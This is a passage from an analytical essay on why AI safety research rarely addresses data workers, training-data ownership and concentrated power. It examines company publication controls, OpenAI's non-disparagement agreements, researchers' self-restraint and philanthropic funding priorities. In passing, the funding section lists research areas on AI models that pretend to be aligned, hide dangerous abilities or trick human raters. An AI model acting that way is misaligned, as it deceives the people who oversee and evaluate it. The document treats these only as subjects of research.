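One possible shared cause is a lack of data. Companies can see how people use their products, when safety measures fail and what material went into training, but outsiders mostly cannot. Strauss and his co-authors think this holds back independent research on deployed systems, and propose that companies give approved researchers access to their records. Such access would help researchers measure whether a chatbot makes users dependent on it. Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for labour, since an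 academic could interview data workers without the company's help, as Perrigo did with the Kenyan workers.

Researchers' training and academic rewards are another possible cause. The search selected papers about language models, mostly from universities known for computer science. A computer scientist may think the ownership of training data is a subject for lawyers, and conference reviewers may agree. Both company and university papers would then leave out copyright, even if nobody was trying to protect a company.

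Research on social media offers a comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published research it examined had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in work on people who share misinformation and rare in work on the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harm that the companies cause. Independent researchers had thus studied company conduct, which industry-linked researchers mostly avoided. The AI papers show a similar division for bias but not for copyright. The comparison shows that outsiders can study a company's conduct, but it does not show whether industry ties changed what people studied or whether companies supported people who already preferred other topics.

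These counts cover only published work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that a company can publish favourable results and withhold others, and that outsiders can rarely tell when it does. Delaney and his co-authors mention more ordinary reasons for not publishing, such as protecting a commercial advantage or avoiding the work of writing a paper. A company's researchers may therefore have studied bias without publishing the results, either because of contracts and publication rules or because nobody thought a paper was worth the effort.

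### Do companies set the agenda for outsiders?

The companies could also be the shared cause. University researchers may follow them in choosing which harms to study, because they use the companies' models, build on their papers and hope to work with them.

Citations lend this argument some support. In Strauss's sample, the companies produced fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After the team controlled for differences in topic, a company paper still had up to about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with 2%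 or less for a university paper.

A few heavily cited papers account for some of this. After adjustment for authorship, OpenAI had 278 citations per paper on only 64 papers. ETO ranked organisations by their number of highly cited safety articles and put Carnegie Mellon first. A company can therefore have a very large citation total because of a handful of papers, while universities produce more of the highly cited research.

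Industry-funded AI papers also increasingly cited one another through 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), which studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. But industry funded only about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, so most citations to company work probably still came from outsiders.

Outsiders can cite a company's paper for its method and still choose their own question. Someone measuring racial bias in chatbots, for example, may cite OpenAI's paper on RLHF because it explains how the chatbots were trained. Strauss's own results give a reason to doubt that companies control the whole agenda, because researchers at the six universities kept publishing on ethics and bias when company researchers turned away from it. Silva and Oduro found that ethics also held steady across the ten conferences, at between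 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety grew quickly. The ethics share did fall to 4.2% at the technical conferences, so the companies may have had some effect there.

There is a stronger case that companies influence outside researchers through the models themselves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 90% of notable AI models came from industry by 2024, so a university researcher who wants to study an advanced system usually has to study one that a company built. This dependence may steer research toward the product, even if the company has never tried to influence the researcher. The paper also argues that company priorities already affect which safety questions people investigate, but its evidence is that companies themselves prefer alignment and testing. That does not show whether outsiders would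 otherwise have chosen differently.

Companies may also influence what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro examine the safety frameworks in which companies state which dangers would make them hold back or restrict a model. Most of these list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only two of the frameworks they discuss, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere, cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that the tests affect which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but they measured only the published papers and did not trace any of them to a framework.

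The evidence on co-authorship is mixed. *A narrowing of AI research?* found that companies collaborated actively with the most prestigious universities, but Strauss and his co-authors found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between their two groups. In the count of 2,328 conference papers, Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 and led only 42. On the other 65 they joined projects led from elsewhere, perhaps often as mentors.

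Other ties to companies would not appear in a list of authors. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier findings that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry, and that 59% of papers on ethics and society in leading AI journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies. The second figure supports the idea that few academics are fully independent. It also shows that people with such ties still write about ethics, although the ties may affect what they write.

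The companies probably influence how outsiders do alignment research more than which social harms academics study. The companies' methods spread through citations and models, and people who use those methods tend to look at a model's answers. It is therefore hard to separate the agenda-setting argument from the rival explanation that the field's methods would leave out the criticism no matter who had invented them. To separate the two, we would need to know whether alignment researchers paid more attention to data workers before they came to rely on company models.

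### The missing count of labour papers

None of Strauss's eight categories is about labour. A paper on raters' wages could have been counted under ethics and bias, which includes structural inequality, or under policy and governance, and readers could not tell from the published totals. The concentration of power has no category of its own either. It might fall under policy and governance, an area that company researchers gave low priority throughout the period. The sample also ends in March 2025, while more than 40% of the 2,328 conference papers date from 2026, so the comparison misses much of the field's recent growth.

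Silva and Oduro counted 58 papers on labour but did not separate company authors from university authors. Checking where each paper's authors worked would take little time. If company employees wrote a much smaller share of the labour papers than of all the conference papers, that would be better evidence for the employment explanation than the gap in research on bias is.

Employment at an AI company has not always prevented such work. *Decolonial AI*, which criticises data labelling, came partly from DeepMind. Silva and Oduro based their list of ethics topics partly on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, whose approach Strauss and his co-authors credit to DeepMind. *Decolonial AI* and the taxonomy both appeared before ChatGPT turned language models into a major consumer business, so they don't show whether a company researcher could publish the same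 criticism as easily today.

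## Were company researchers silenced, or did they hold back?

*Decolonial AI*, published in July 2020, described data labelling as a form of extraction. Two of its three authors, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, worked at DeepMind, and both kept their jobs. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the ethical AI team at DeepMind's owner, Google, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

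Company researchers may have published little criticism of AI companies because their employers formally restricted them, because they held back, or because people with other priorities were more likely to work there. Each explanation would leave the same gap in the published record, so distinguishing between them requires evidence beyond paper counts, which contracts, leaked documents and employee testimony sometimes provide.

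### OpenAI's agreements with former staff

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity, often worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. Employees received this stake in the company as part of their pay, and it became theirs ("vested") over time. The equity documents required anyone who left to sign a "general release", but did not set out its terms. OpenAI then gave departing employees an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

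The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the arrangement in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and he had not known about it. OpenAI then wrote to former employees to release them from the ban. Piper was confident that nearly everyone who had signed since 2019 received this message. The exceptions were people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them, such as its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

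OpenAI's threat could keep people quiet even if it would not have held up in court, because anyone who tested it risked losing their equity and having to pay legal costs. Some readers doubted that OpenAI could have enforced a promise to sign unspecified terms.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that followed the exposure, listed former staff and estimated that over 500 of them might have signed. Only five had publicly said they had been released. The list included a co-founder of Anthropic, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano, then head of safety at its US counterpart. The ban may have covered people whose new jobs involved assessing OpenAI's models.

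Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing them.

OpenAI's ban stopped former employees from criticizing the company about anything, whether data workers' wages in Nairobi or the risk of catastrophe, so it does not explain why alignment researchers wrote so much more about catastrophe. It also did not apply to most of the people whose papers could have discussed data workers, because they were still at a company or had never worked for one.

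### Permission to publish

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* explains that scientists at technology companies generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval before they publish.

Gebru's dispute began with a review of this kind. She and her co-authors had written about problems with ever larger language models, including their energy use, their biases and the difficulty of checking what is in huge collections of web text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions for staying and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet them. Google ended her employment at once.

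Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation. He said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, and that it ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru answered that she had not resigned. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work, without giving Google's account. Gebru's paper was still unpublished at the time. A conference published it in March 2021, so the conference's reviewers evidently did not think the omissions were fatal.

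On either account, Google's managers tried to stop a paper that criticised a technology central to its business. The case is good evidence that the company restricted research on ethics, but weaker evidence about alignment research, because Gebru belonged to the ethics community. Later that December, Reuters reported from internal documents that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone.

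DeepMind also restricted what its researchers said about catastrophic risk. A former member of its communications and policy staff described the rules in a comment on a 2026 post by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher. From 2018, when the commenter started there, these staff monitored all external statements to keep secrets and protect the company's reputation. They could refuse a request to speak, edit the text or send the researcher for training. When journalists or others asked whether AI might threaten human survival, researchers had guidance to dismiss the idea as alarmism from science fiction and turn the conversation to health or climate.

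According to the commenter, employees campaigned internally for months before researchers could acknowledge the danger more freely and the safety team could publish more about it. The resistance came from middle managers, not from the top of the company. This account complicates the idea that companies allowed talk of catastrophe because it suited them. The subject was unwelcome at DeepMind too, and became acceptable because some employees cared enough to argue for it. A similar campaign for data workers would have needed employees who cared as much about them.

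More recent restrictions have been commercially motivated. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made approval harder to get. Researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that rivals could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad. A paper on raters' pay might well embarrass the company, even though it would give competitors little technical help.

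The reported dispute at OpenAI is closer to criticism of the company itself. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was under growing pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written that the company should build solutions as well as publish on difficult subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI said it had appointed a chief economist and widened the team's work. The disputed research was about people who might lose work to AI, not the people who label its training data, but the dispute still suggests that a company may be less willing to publish findings on economic harm than on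 technical safety.

Reviews can delay a finding without suppressing it. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, wrote in 2026 that he was publishing less than before. Some of his work was too routine for a paper, and some would have revealed confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some made models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would have meant arguing with colleagues who worried about helping competitors. None of these reasons would apply to a study of whether raters earn a fair wage.

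Companies can also restrict research before it produces results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* cites four Meta employees who gave internal documents to the US Congress. They alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used virtual-reality products. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletions would have protected children's privacy. An AI company could similarly avoid finding out what its contractors pay data workers. Anthropic's statement that outside platforms manage its data workers would be consistent with this, but companies also use contractors for convenience.

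### Ngo's account of fear

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. His August 2026 post, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), is about how alignment researchers helped speed up the race to build human-level AI. Much of his explanation is self-restraint.

According to Ngo, many researchers decided whether a project was justified by asking whether it would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. The answer depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe, so researchers drawn to a project because it is exciting, prestigious or well paid can usually find a scenario in which it helps. Colleagues could have limited this by challenging weak justifications in public, but Ngo argues that they rarely did, because of an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a strong habit of assuming good faith. As a result,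 outsiders could not tell who was sincere, rationalising or lying.

One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. He remembers its leader, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined, and Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of the project's code. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalled telling everyone involved that the argument was poor, but this dissent did not reach the public.

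Looking back, Ngo thinks he had been "flinching away" from the possibility that Altman was not being honest. In 2022 or 2023, Altman argued that faster progress would be safer, because a long delay would let powerful chips accumulate and make a later jump in AI more sudden. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the accumulation Altman had warned about.

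Ngo also admits that he once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did it because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. Nobody had told him to vote that way, so this is a clear case of self-restraint, though it also helped to discourage someone else's criticism. Ngo is describing his motives years later, after turning against the companies, and may remember them as simpler than they were. But he has less reason to invent a story about his own cowardice than one about another person's.

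Ngo criticises Christiano most because Christiano had the greatest influence of the researchers. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, only an endorsement of its safety team. He grants that employees do not normally criticise their employer in public, and says that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. But he objects that people trusted OpenAI partly because they trusted Christiano, and did not know that Christiano would keep any criticism to himself.

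### When incentives change beliefs

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to resist these pressures. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. The group published none of this because it did not want to speed up AI. It got almost no credit, and for the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit added that people admire Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI in protest, while someone who had foreseen the problem and never joined would probably have gone unnoticed.

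His larger point was that people's beliefs shift until the choice that brings them money or status seems harmless, or even helpful. He thought people seldom knowingly choose to do harm for those rewards. In his view, intelligence does not protect them, because clever people are better at justifying their choices.

If this is right, self-restraint and honest disagreement are harder to separate. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company thinking that data workers deserve better pay, and after three years sincerely believes that the problem belongs to contractors and governments. She no longer holds her earlier opinion, so she isn't hiding it. If asked whether the company had ever silenced her, she would truthfully say no.

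A theory that attributes beliefs to incentives can be used to explain away any opinion. One commenter on Ngo's post argued that many of the disputes Ngo attributes to motivated reasoning are ordinary disagreements about the future. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work has less reason to object when researchers make those systems more capable. Another commenter pointed out that Ngo had gained respect by attacking the companies, so incentives could be shaping his beliefs too. To show that employment changed someone's mind, we would need a record of what that person thought before taking the job.

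Some employees hold back for reasons other than fear. Marks told Ngo that he avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for any group because he wants readers to take his technical statements at face value. He found Anthropic's leaders reasonable when safety staff asked for something, but added that if they had fooled him, they could fool others. He also warned people considering a job at an AI company that its employees might mislead them, for instance by selecting favourable evidence. Marks is willing to criticise his industry, but his rule against denouncing groups would keep most criticism of companies out of his public writing even if Anthropic let him publish whatever he liked.

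### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Less than a month after Ngo's post, Christiano returned to OpenAI in a different role. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that he was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. He would also attend meetings of the company's own board as a nonvoting observer. Christiano was a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the foundation said he would recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

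In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was blunter about the danger of AI than about OpenAI's own conduct. He estimated a 4% risk of losing control of AI over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable, and he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion". But he wrote that his appointment was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that outsiders should judge every developer by results they could verify.

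Ngo objected publicly and gave up his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre where he considered Christiano the main influence. He took the appointment as a commitment not to talk honestly about OpenAI. He said ties to the company had led alignment researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with less integrity.

Others defended the decision as a sensible division of labour, in which some thoughtful people could give up their public voice to argue from inside powerful institutions while others stayed independent and spoke freely. One reader replied that it was crazy to accept that people had to choose between the two. In the same discussion, readers thought Christiano had softened the tone of his statement because he was now a director. They disagreed about how much this mattered, since he still sounded more alarmed in it than in much of his earlier writing.

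Readers also asked about the agreement Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that it was the standard one and that he had never discussed it publicly, and he gave a timeline. He said that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the US government and still owned none. He disagreed with parts of the legal and practical analysis that critics had published. One reader had treated his silence about the agreement as a reason to doubt that he would blow the whistle on OpenAI in future, but found his reply fairly reasonable.

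The agreement cannot explain the silence that Ngo complained about, because Christiano still worked at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI also could not have threatened his equity once he was in government, because he had none by then. The ban itself may still have bound him until OpenAI released its former staff, and a government official who evaluates companies has other reasons to be careful about what he says. The threat that AI might kill most people did not make him silent in 2026, when he named OpenAI among the companies that were not on track, though only as part of the industry.

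### Who joins in the first place

Companies may not need to silence researchers who weren't critical of them when they joined. Ngo says Christiano was working seriously on alignment by 2013, four years before he went to OpenAI. Ngo also recalls that DeepMind's team working on the safety of human-level AI had trouble recruiting in 2018 because few machine-learning researchers took the idea seriously. The team mainly hired people without a conventional background in the field. These employees had chosen to work on catastrophic risk before they had a salary or shares to protect.

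Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had specialised in AI safety before it hired them, so the company did not have to redirect them from studying wages or data ownership to studying catastrophic risk. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their earlier careers. Tomek Korbak had studied the alignment of language models for his doctorate and then worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misaligned AI.

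*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls one version of this process "industrial selection". A company finds scientists whose views and methods already suit it, funds them, and otherwise leaves them alone. The money lets them publish more, which helps them get better jobs, so their approach spreads even though nobody has changed an opinion or hidden a result. The examples come mostly from medicine, tobacco and social media. The idea fits what is known about hiring at AI companies, but nobody has compared the people they hired with the people they rejected.

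Departures can have the same effect. In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which has since supported research by data workers on their own working conditions. When someone with her interests leaves a company, the criticism continues elsewhere, and the researchers who remain have slightly more uniform interests. Google's remaining researchers would then seem uninterested in the subject, although a dispute over publication had contributed to her departure. Restriction can therefore lead to selection, so the two are not always separate causes.

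### Employees who spoke out

Many company researchers criticise their employers when the subject is catastrophe. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to build frontier models. A few weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Korbak and his co-authors report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Employees also have some power inside OpenAI. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) describes one internal conflict, using leaked Slack messages.

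Speaking out can still be risky. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI used to let staff disagree openly and encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They argue that the company fired them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak because they no longer know where the limits are. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The three deny being the source of a leak to the press.

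Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the three, the dismissals could lead hundreds of other employees to hold back without being told to, because they may not know what those grounds were. But the three described a culture in which they had been free to raise concerns until then, so their letter is poor evidence that fear kept OpenAI's safety staff quiet in earlier years, when alignment researchers were already writing little about labour or data.

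People who worked in the industry have also criticized how companies take data, though few cases are known. Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI in November 2023 because he objected to training models on copyrighted work without permission. Suchir Balaji, who had helped to collect training data at OpenAI, told the New York Times in October 2024 that he thought the company had broken copyright law. He had also co-authored the paper on WebGPT, a project that some of his colleagues regarded as alignment research. Both men spoke publicly after leaving their companies, and Balaji did so after OpenAI had dropped its ban.

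*Decolonial AI* is stronger counter-evidence in one respect, because Mohamed and Isaac were still at DeepMind when they published it. But its cases, Cambridge Analytica and the American health-care algorithm, concerned other organisations. An employer can more easily tolerate a general theory of extraction than a study of what its own contractors pay.

Of the three charges, Ngo directly discusses only concentrated power. He accuses the community of giving Altman, and to a lesser extent Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt while they pursued it. His examples do not concern data workers or the ownership of training data, but his account arguably applies even more strongly there, since a researcher who was afraid to annoy OpenAI over the risk of extinction would have been even less likely to do so over wages.

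But researchers can only hold back opinions they have. Ngo had doubts about OpenAI's strategy and shied away from them. Neither he nor anyone who replied to him described wanting to write about raters' pay or the taking of data and then deciding not to. Selection is the more likely explanation for these two charges because, judging by their careers, most of the people involved seem to have arrived with another problem in mind. The evidence for restriction is stronger for research on ethics and economic harm, which staff at Google and OpenAI wanted to publish and managers objected to.

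## Did philanthropic funders steer the field away?

Many of the researchers AI companies hired were already committed to working on catastrophic risk. Philanthropists may have influenced that commitment, since they pay for much of the training and research outside the companies. A funder could keep labour and data off the agenda by supporting people who care more about other problems, choosing projects on those problems, or making applicants nervous about what they write.

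Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, dominates this funding. It chooses grants mainly on behalf of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of the grants. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to effective altruism. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Open Philanthropy supports.

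### Who pays for safety research

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

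The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, compares Coefficient with other donors. The table shows the six donors that expect to give the most in 2026, leaving out one new fund that plans to give $20 million.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
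| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and some money may appear twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient's budget is growing quickly, but its share of the total, including the smaller funders on the list, would fall from a little over 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026.

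Much less of this money is visible in published research. In the count of 2,328 safety papers, researchers thanked Open Philanthropy in 120, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes small grants) in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy had far more reach than any other philanthropic funder, but researchers credited it in only about 5% of the papers. Even if it had forbidden all of those researchers to write about wages, that would not explain the other 95%.

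The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only the start of each paper's acknowledgements and researchers do not always thank the donor who funds their institute. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led the most papers (48), and Open Philanthropy has been one of its funders.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. OpenAI had originally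 asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded with this larger plan.

The same document disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers at the time could take these relationships into account, but from August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally disclosed such ties only internally, and it removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. Critics pointed out that its policy did not require staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from a decision.

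People still disagree about how much the grant mattered to OpenAI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had looked at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The participant thought OpenAI would more likely have raised its next round sooner. Someone replied that OpenAI might have run out of money before it was successful enough to attract Microsoft. Richard Ngo cites a report that OpenAI received only $133 million of the $1 billion its first backers pledged. If that is right, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI.

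The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences, and the Center is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Together with Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, these funders expect to provide nearly four-fifths of the philanthropic money on the bulletin's list in 2026.

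These ties differ in strength. Moskovitz and Tallinn made their fortunes before Anthropic existed. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team responsible for its safety grants. But the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so its money cannot explain what alignment researchers wrote before then.

An investor has an obvious reason to discourage criticism of the company, but Open Philanthropy's staff did not behave as if this was their aim. In late 2024 a member of its AI governance team wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticised them too rarely. A colleague collected examples of such criticism, though two of the people on the list were journalists whom Open Philanthropy had not funded. All this concerned safety,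 but a funder that wants more criticism of Anthropic's safety record is unlikely to turn down a study of wages in order to protect Anthropic, and more likely to do so because it considers wages a smaller problem.

### What the calls for proposals exclude

The wording of the calls for proposals supports that reading. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research offered about $40 million in 2025 for work in 21 areas, such as models that pretend to be aligned, models that hide dangerous abilities, and methods for reading a model's internal activity. None of the areas covers data workers or consent to data use. One area includes human raters, as people an AI might trick into giving it undeserved scores.

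Researchers could also use the grants to pay companies that produce human data, so Open Philanthropy was prepared to fund the labour that critics worry about. But the call sets no terms for the workers' pay. Such a condition would have cost little and would not have required a new research area.

The call describes its list as biased towards areas that its evaluators know, and warns that they may ask applicants to connect a proposal to the funder's main worries. The funder worries that nearly human-level AI agents might develop goals of their own, and that present methods might fail on systems far more capable than people. Under these rules, a researcher could plausibly ask for money to test whether better-paid raters are harder to fool, but it would be much more difficult to get money to study whether raters' pay is fair.

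Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, explicitly excluded policy research without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Of the three charges, only concentrated power might meet that test, since neither low wages in Nairobi nor the use of people's writing without permission threatens a global catastrophe. The call lists antitrust law among its legal topics, and the staff member who wrote in 2024 named concentration of power among the dangers that might prove most worrying. A project on how one company could use AI to seize control of a country would have a good chance of funding, but a project on the price of cloud computing would have to show a link to catastrophe.

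Coefficient expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but it also wrote that familiarity with the thinking behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's odds. It meant disagreement about whether catastrophic risk is real and how to reduce it, and it has funded people who doubt that AI poses risks on that scale. Someone who accepts the risk but wants to spend the money on data workers' contracts disagrees with the funder in a different way, which the call does not allow for.

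Donors normally choose which subjects to fund. In a debate about critics and funding, one commenter asked whether an animal-rights foundation shouldn't be free to prefer applicants who care about animals. Another replied that research may become less reliable if only people who share an assumption can get paid to do it. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on what other funding is available. A foundation that supplies 5% of a field's money can specialise without much effect on the field, but one that supplies 70% largely decides what the field studies.

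Coefficient also funds work on other harms. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient programme, worth $10 million to $30 million, on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. It funds research and policy work, not the building of new AI tools. A study of Kenyan data workers would at least concern people the programme is meant to help. However, the programme is much smaller than the $1 billion for AI safety, and it opened only in 2026. It is also run separately from the safety programme, so an alignment researcher who depends on safety funding might never apply to it.

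### When a donor closed a subject

A donor's preferences can directly affect research. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several small subjects that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. It also declined to start funding research on whether AI systems could have moral standing, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Moskovitz explained on a forum that such work made people think AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He said reputation was only part of the reason, because every unusual subject also used up his time, energy and political influence.

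Good Ventures reopened the subject in 2025, but the episode shows that a donor can exclude a topic even when the foundation's own experts think it worthwhile. Good Ventures did not publish a full list of what it dropped. People who tried to reconstruct the list named insects, wild animals, digital minds and parts of the rationalist community, an online movement that produced much of the early thinking about AI risk. Nobody has reported a similar decision about labour or data, and if Open Philanthropy had never funded research on data workers, it had no such funding to withdraw.

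Oliver Habryka, who runs an organisation that depended partly on Open Philanthropy, described his own experience of being steered in the same discussion. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in other donors, and he said Open Philanthropy had refused to fund them and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz apologised and said he too wanted more funders. By then Open Philanthropy itself was calling the reliance on one donor a structural risk.

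### Paying for people

Funders may have more influence over who enters the field than over what any one researcher studies. The Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in 2024 that most of the organization's AI money had gone to developing talent and to basic knowledge, because the organization was so unsure which risks and remedies mattered most. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a notice on a website for effective altruists, offers Coefficient's money to projects that prepare society for advanced AI. The notice lists more engagement with effective altruism among the ways these grants can have an effect.

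Suppose a student is equally interested in deceptive AI and in the treatment of data workers. If she chooses deceptive AI, she can find a fellowship, a mentor and, a year later, a salaried job, all supported by the same donors. If she chooses data workers, she may have to find a sociology department with a free place. She will probably never write a proposal about data workers, so nobody has to reject it or change her mind. After a decade of such choices, alignment research would contain few people who wanted to study labour, and there would be no record of a funder turning anyone away.

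Coefficient now also helps to create organisations it thinks should exist, which it describes as part of its job. It has been looking for founders, particularly among the staff of AI companies, and has urged existing grantees to ask for more money. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. An outsider with a new subject has to compete with teams the funder has already encouraged, and Coefficient expects to keep refusing even good proposals.

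This kind of selection fits what we know about researchers' careers, but the evidence covers only opportunities, not outcomes. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare what fellowship recipients later studied with what similar unsuccessful applicants studied.

### Ngo's history of the money

Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy did change the direction of alignment research, though in a way that has little to do with the three charges. He cites how it divided its early grants. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had made the case for AI risk years earlier and worked mainly on mathematical theory. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* confirms the MIRI figure and shows that the grant covered three years, as the OpenAI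 grant did.

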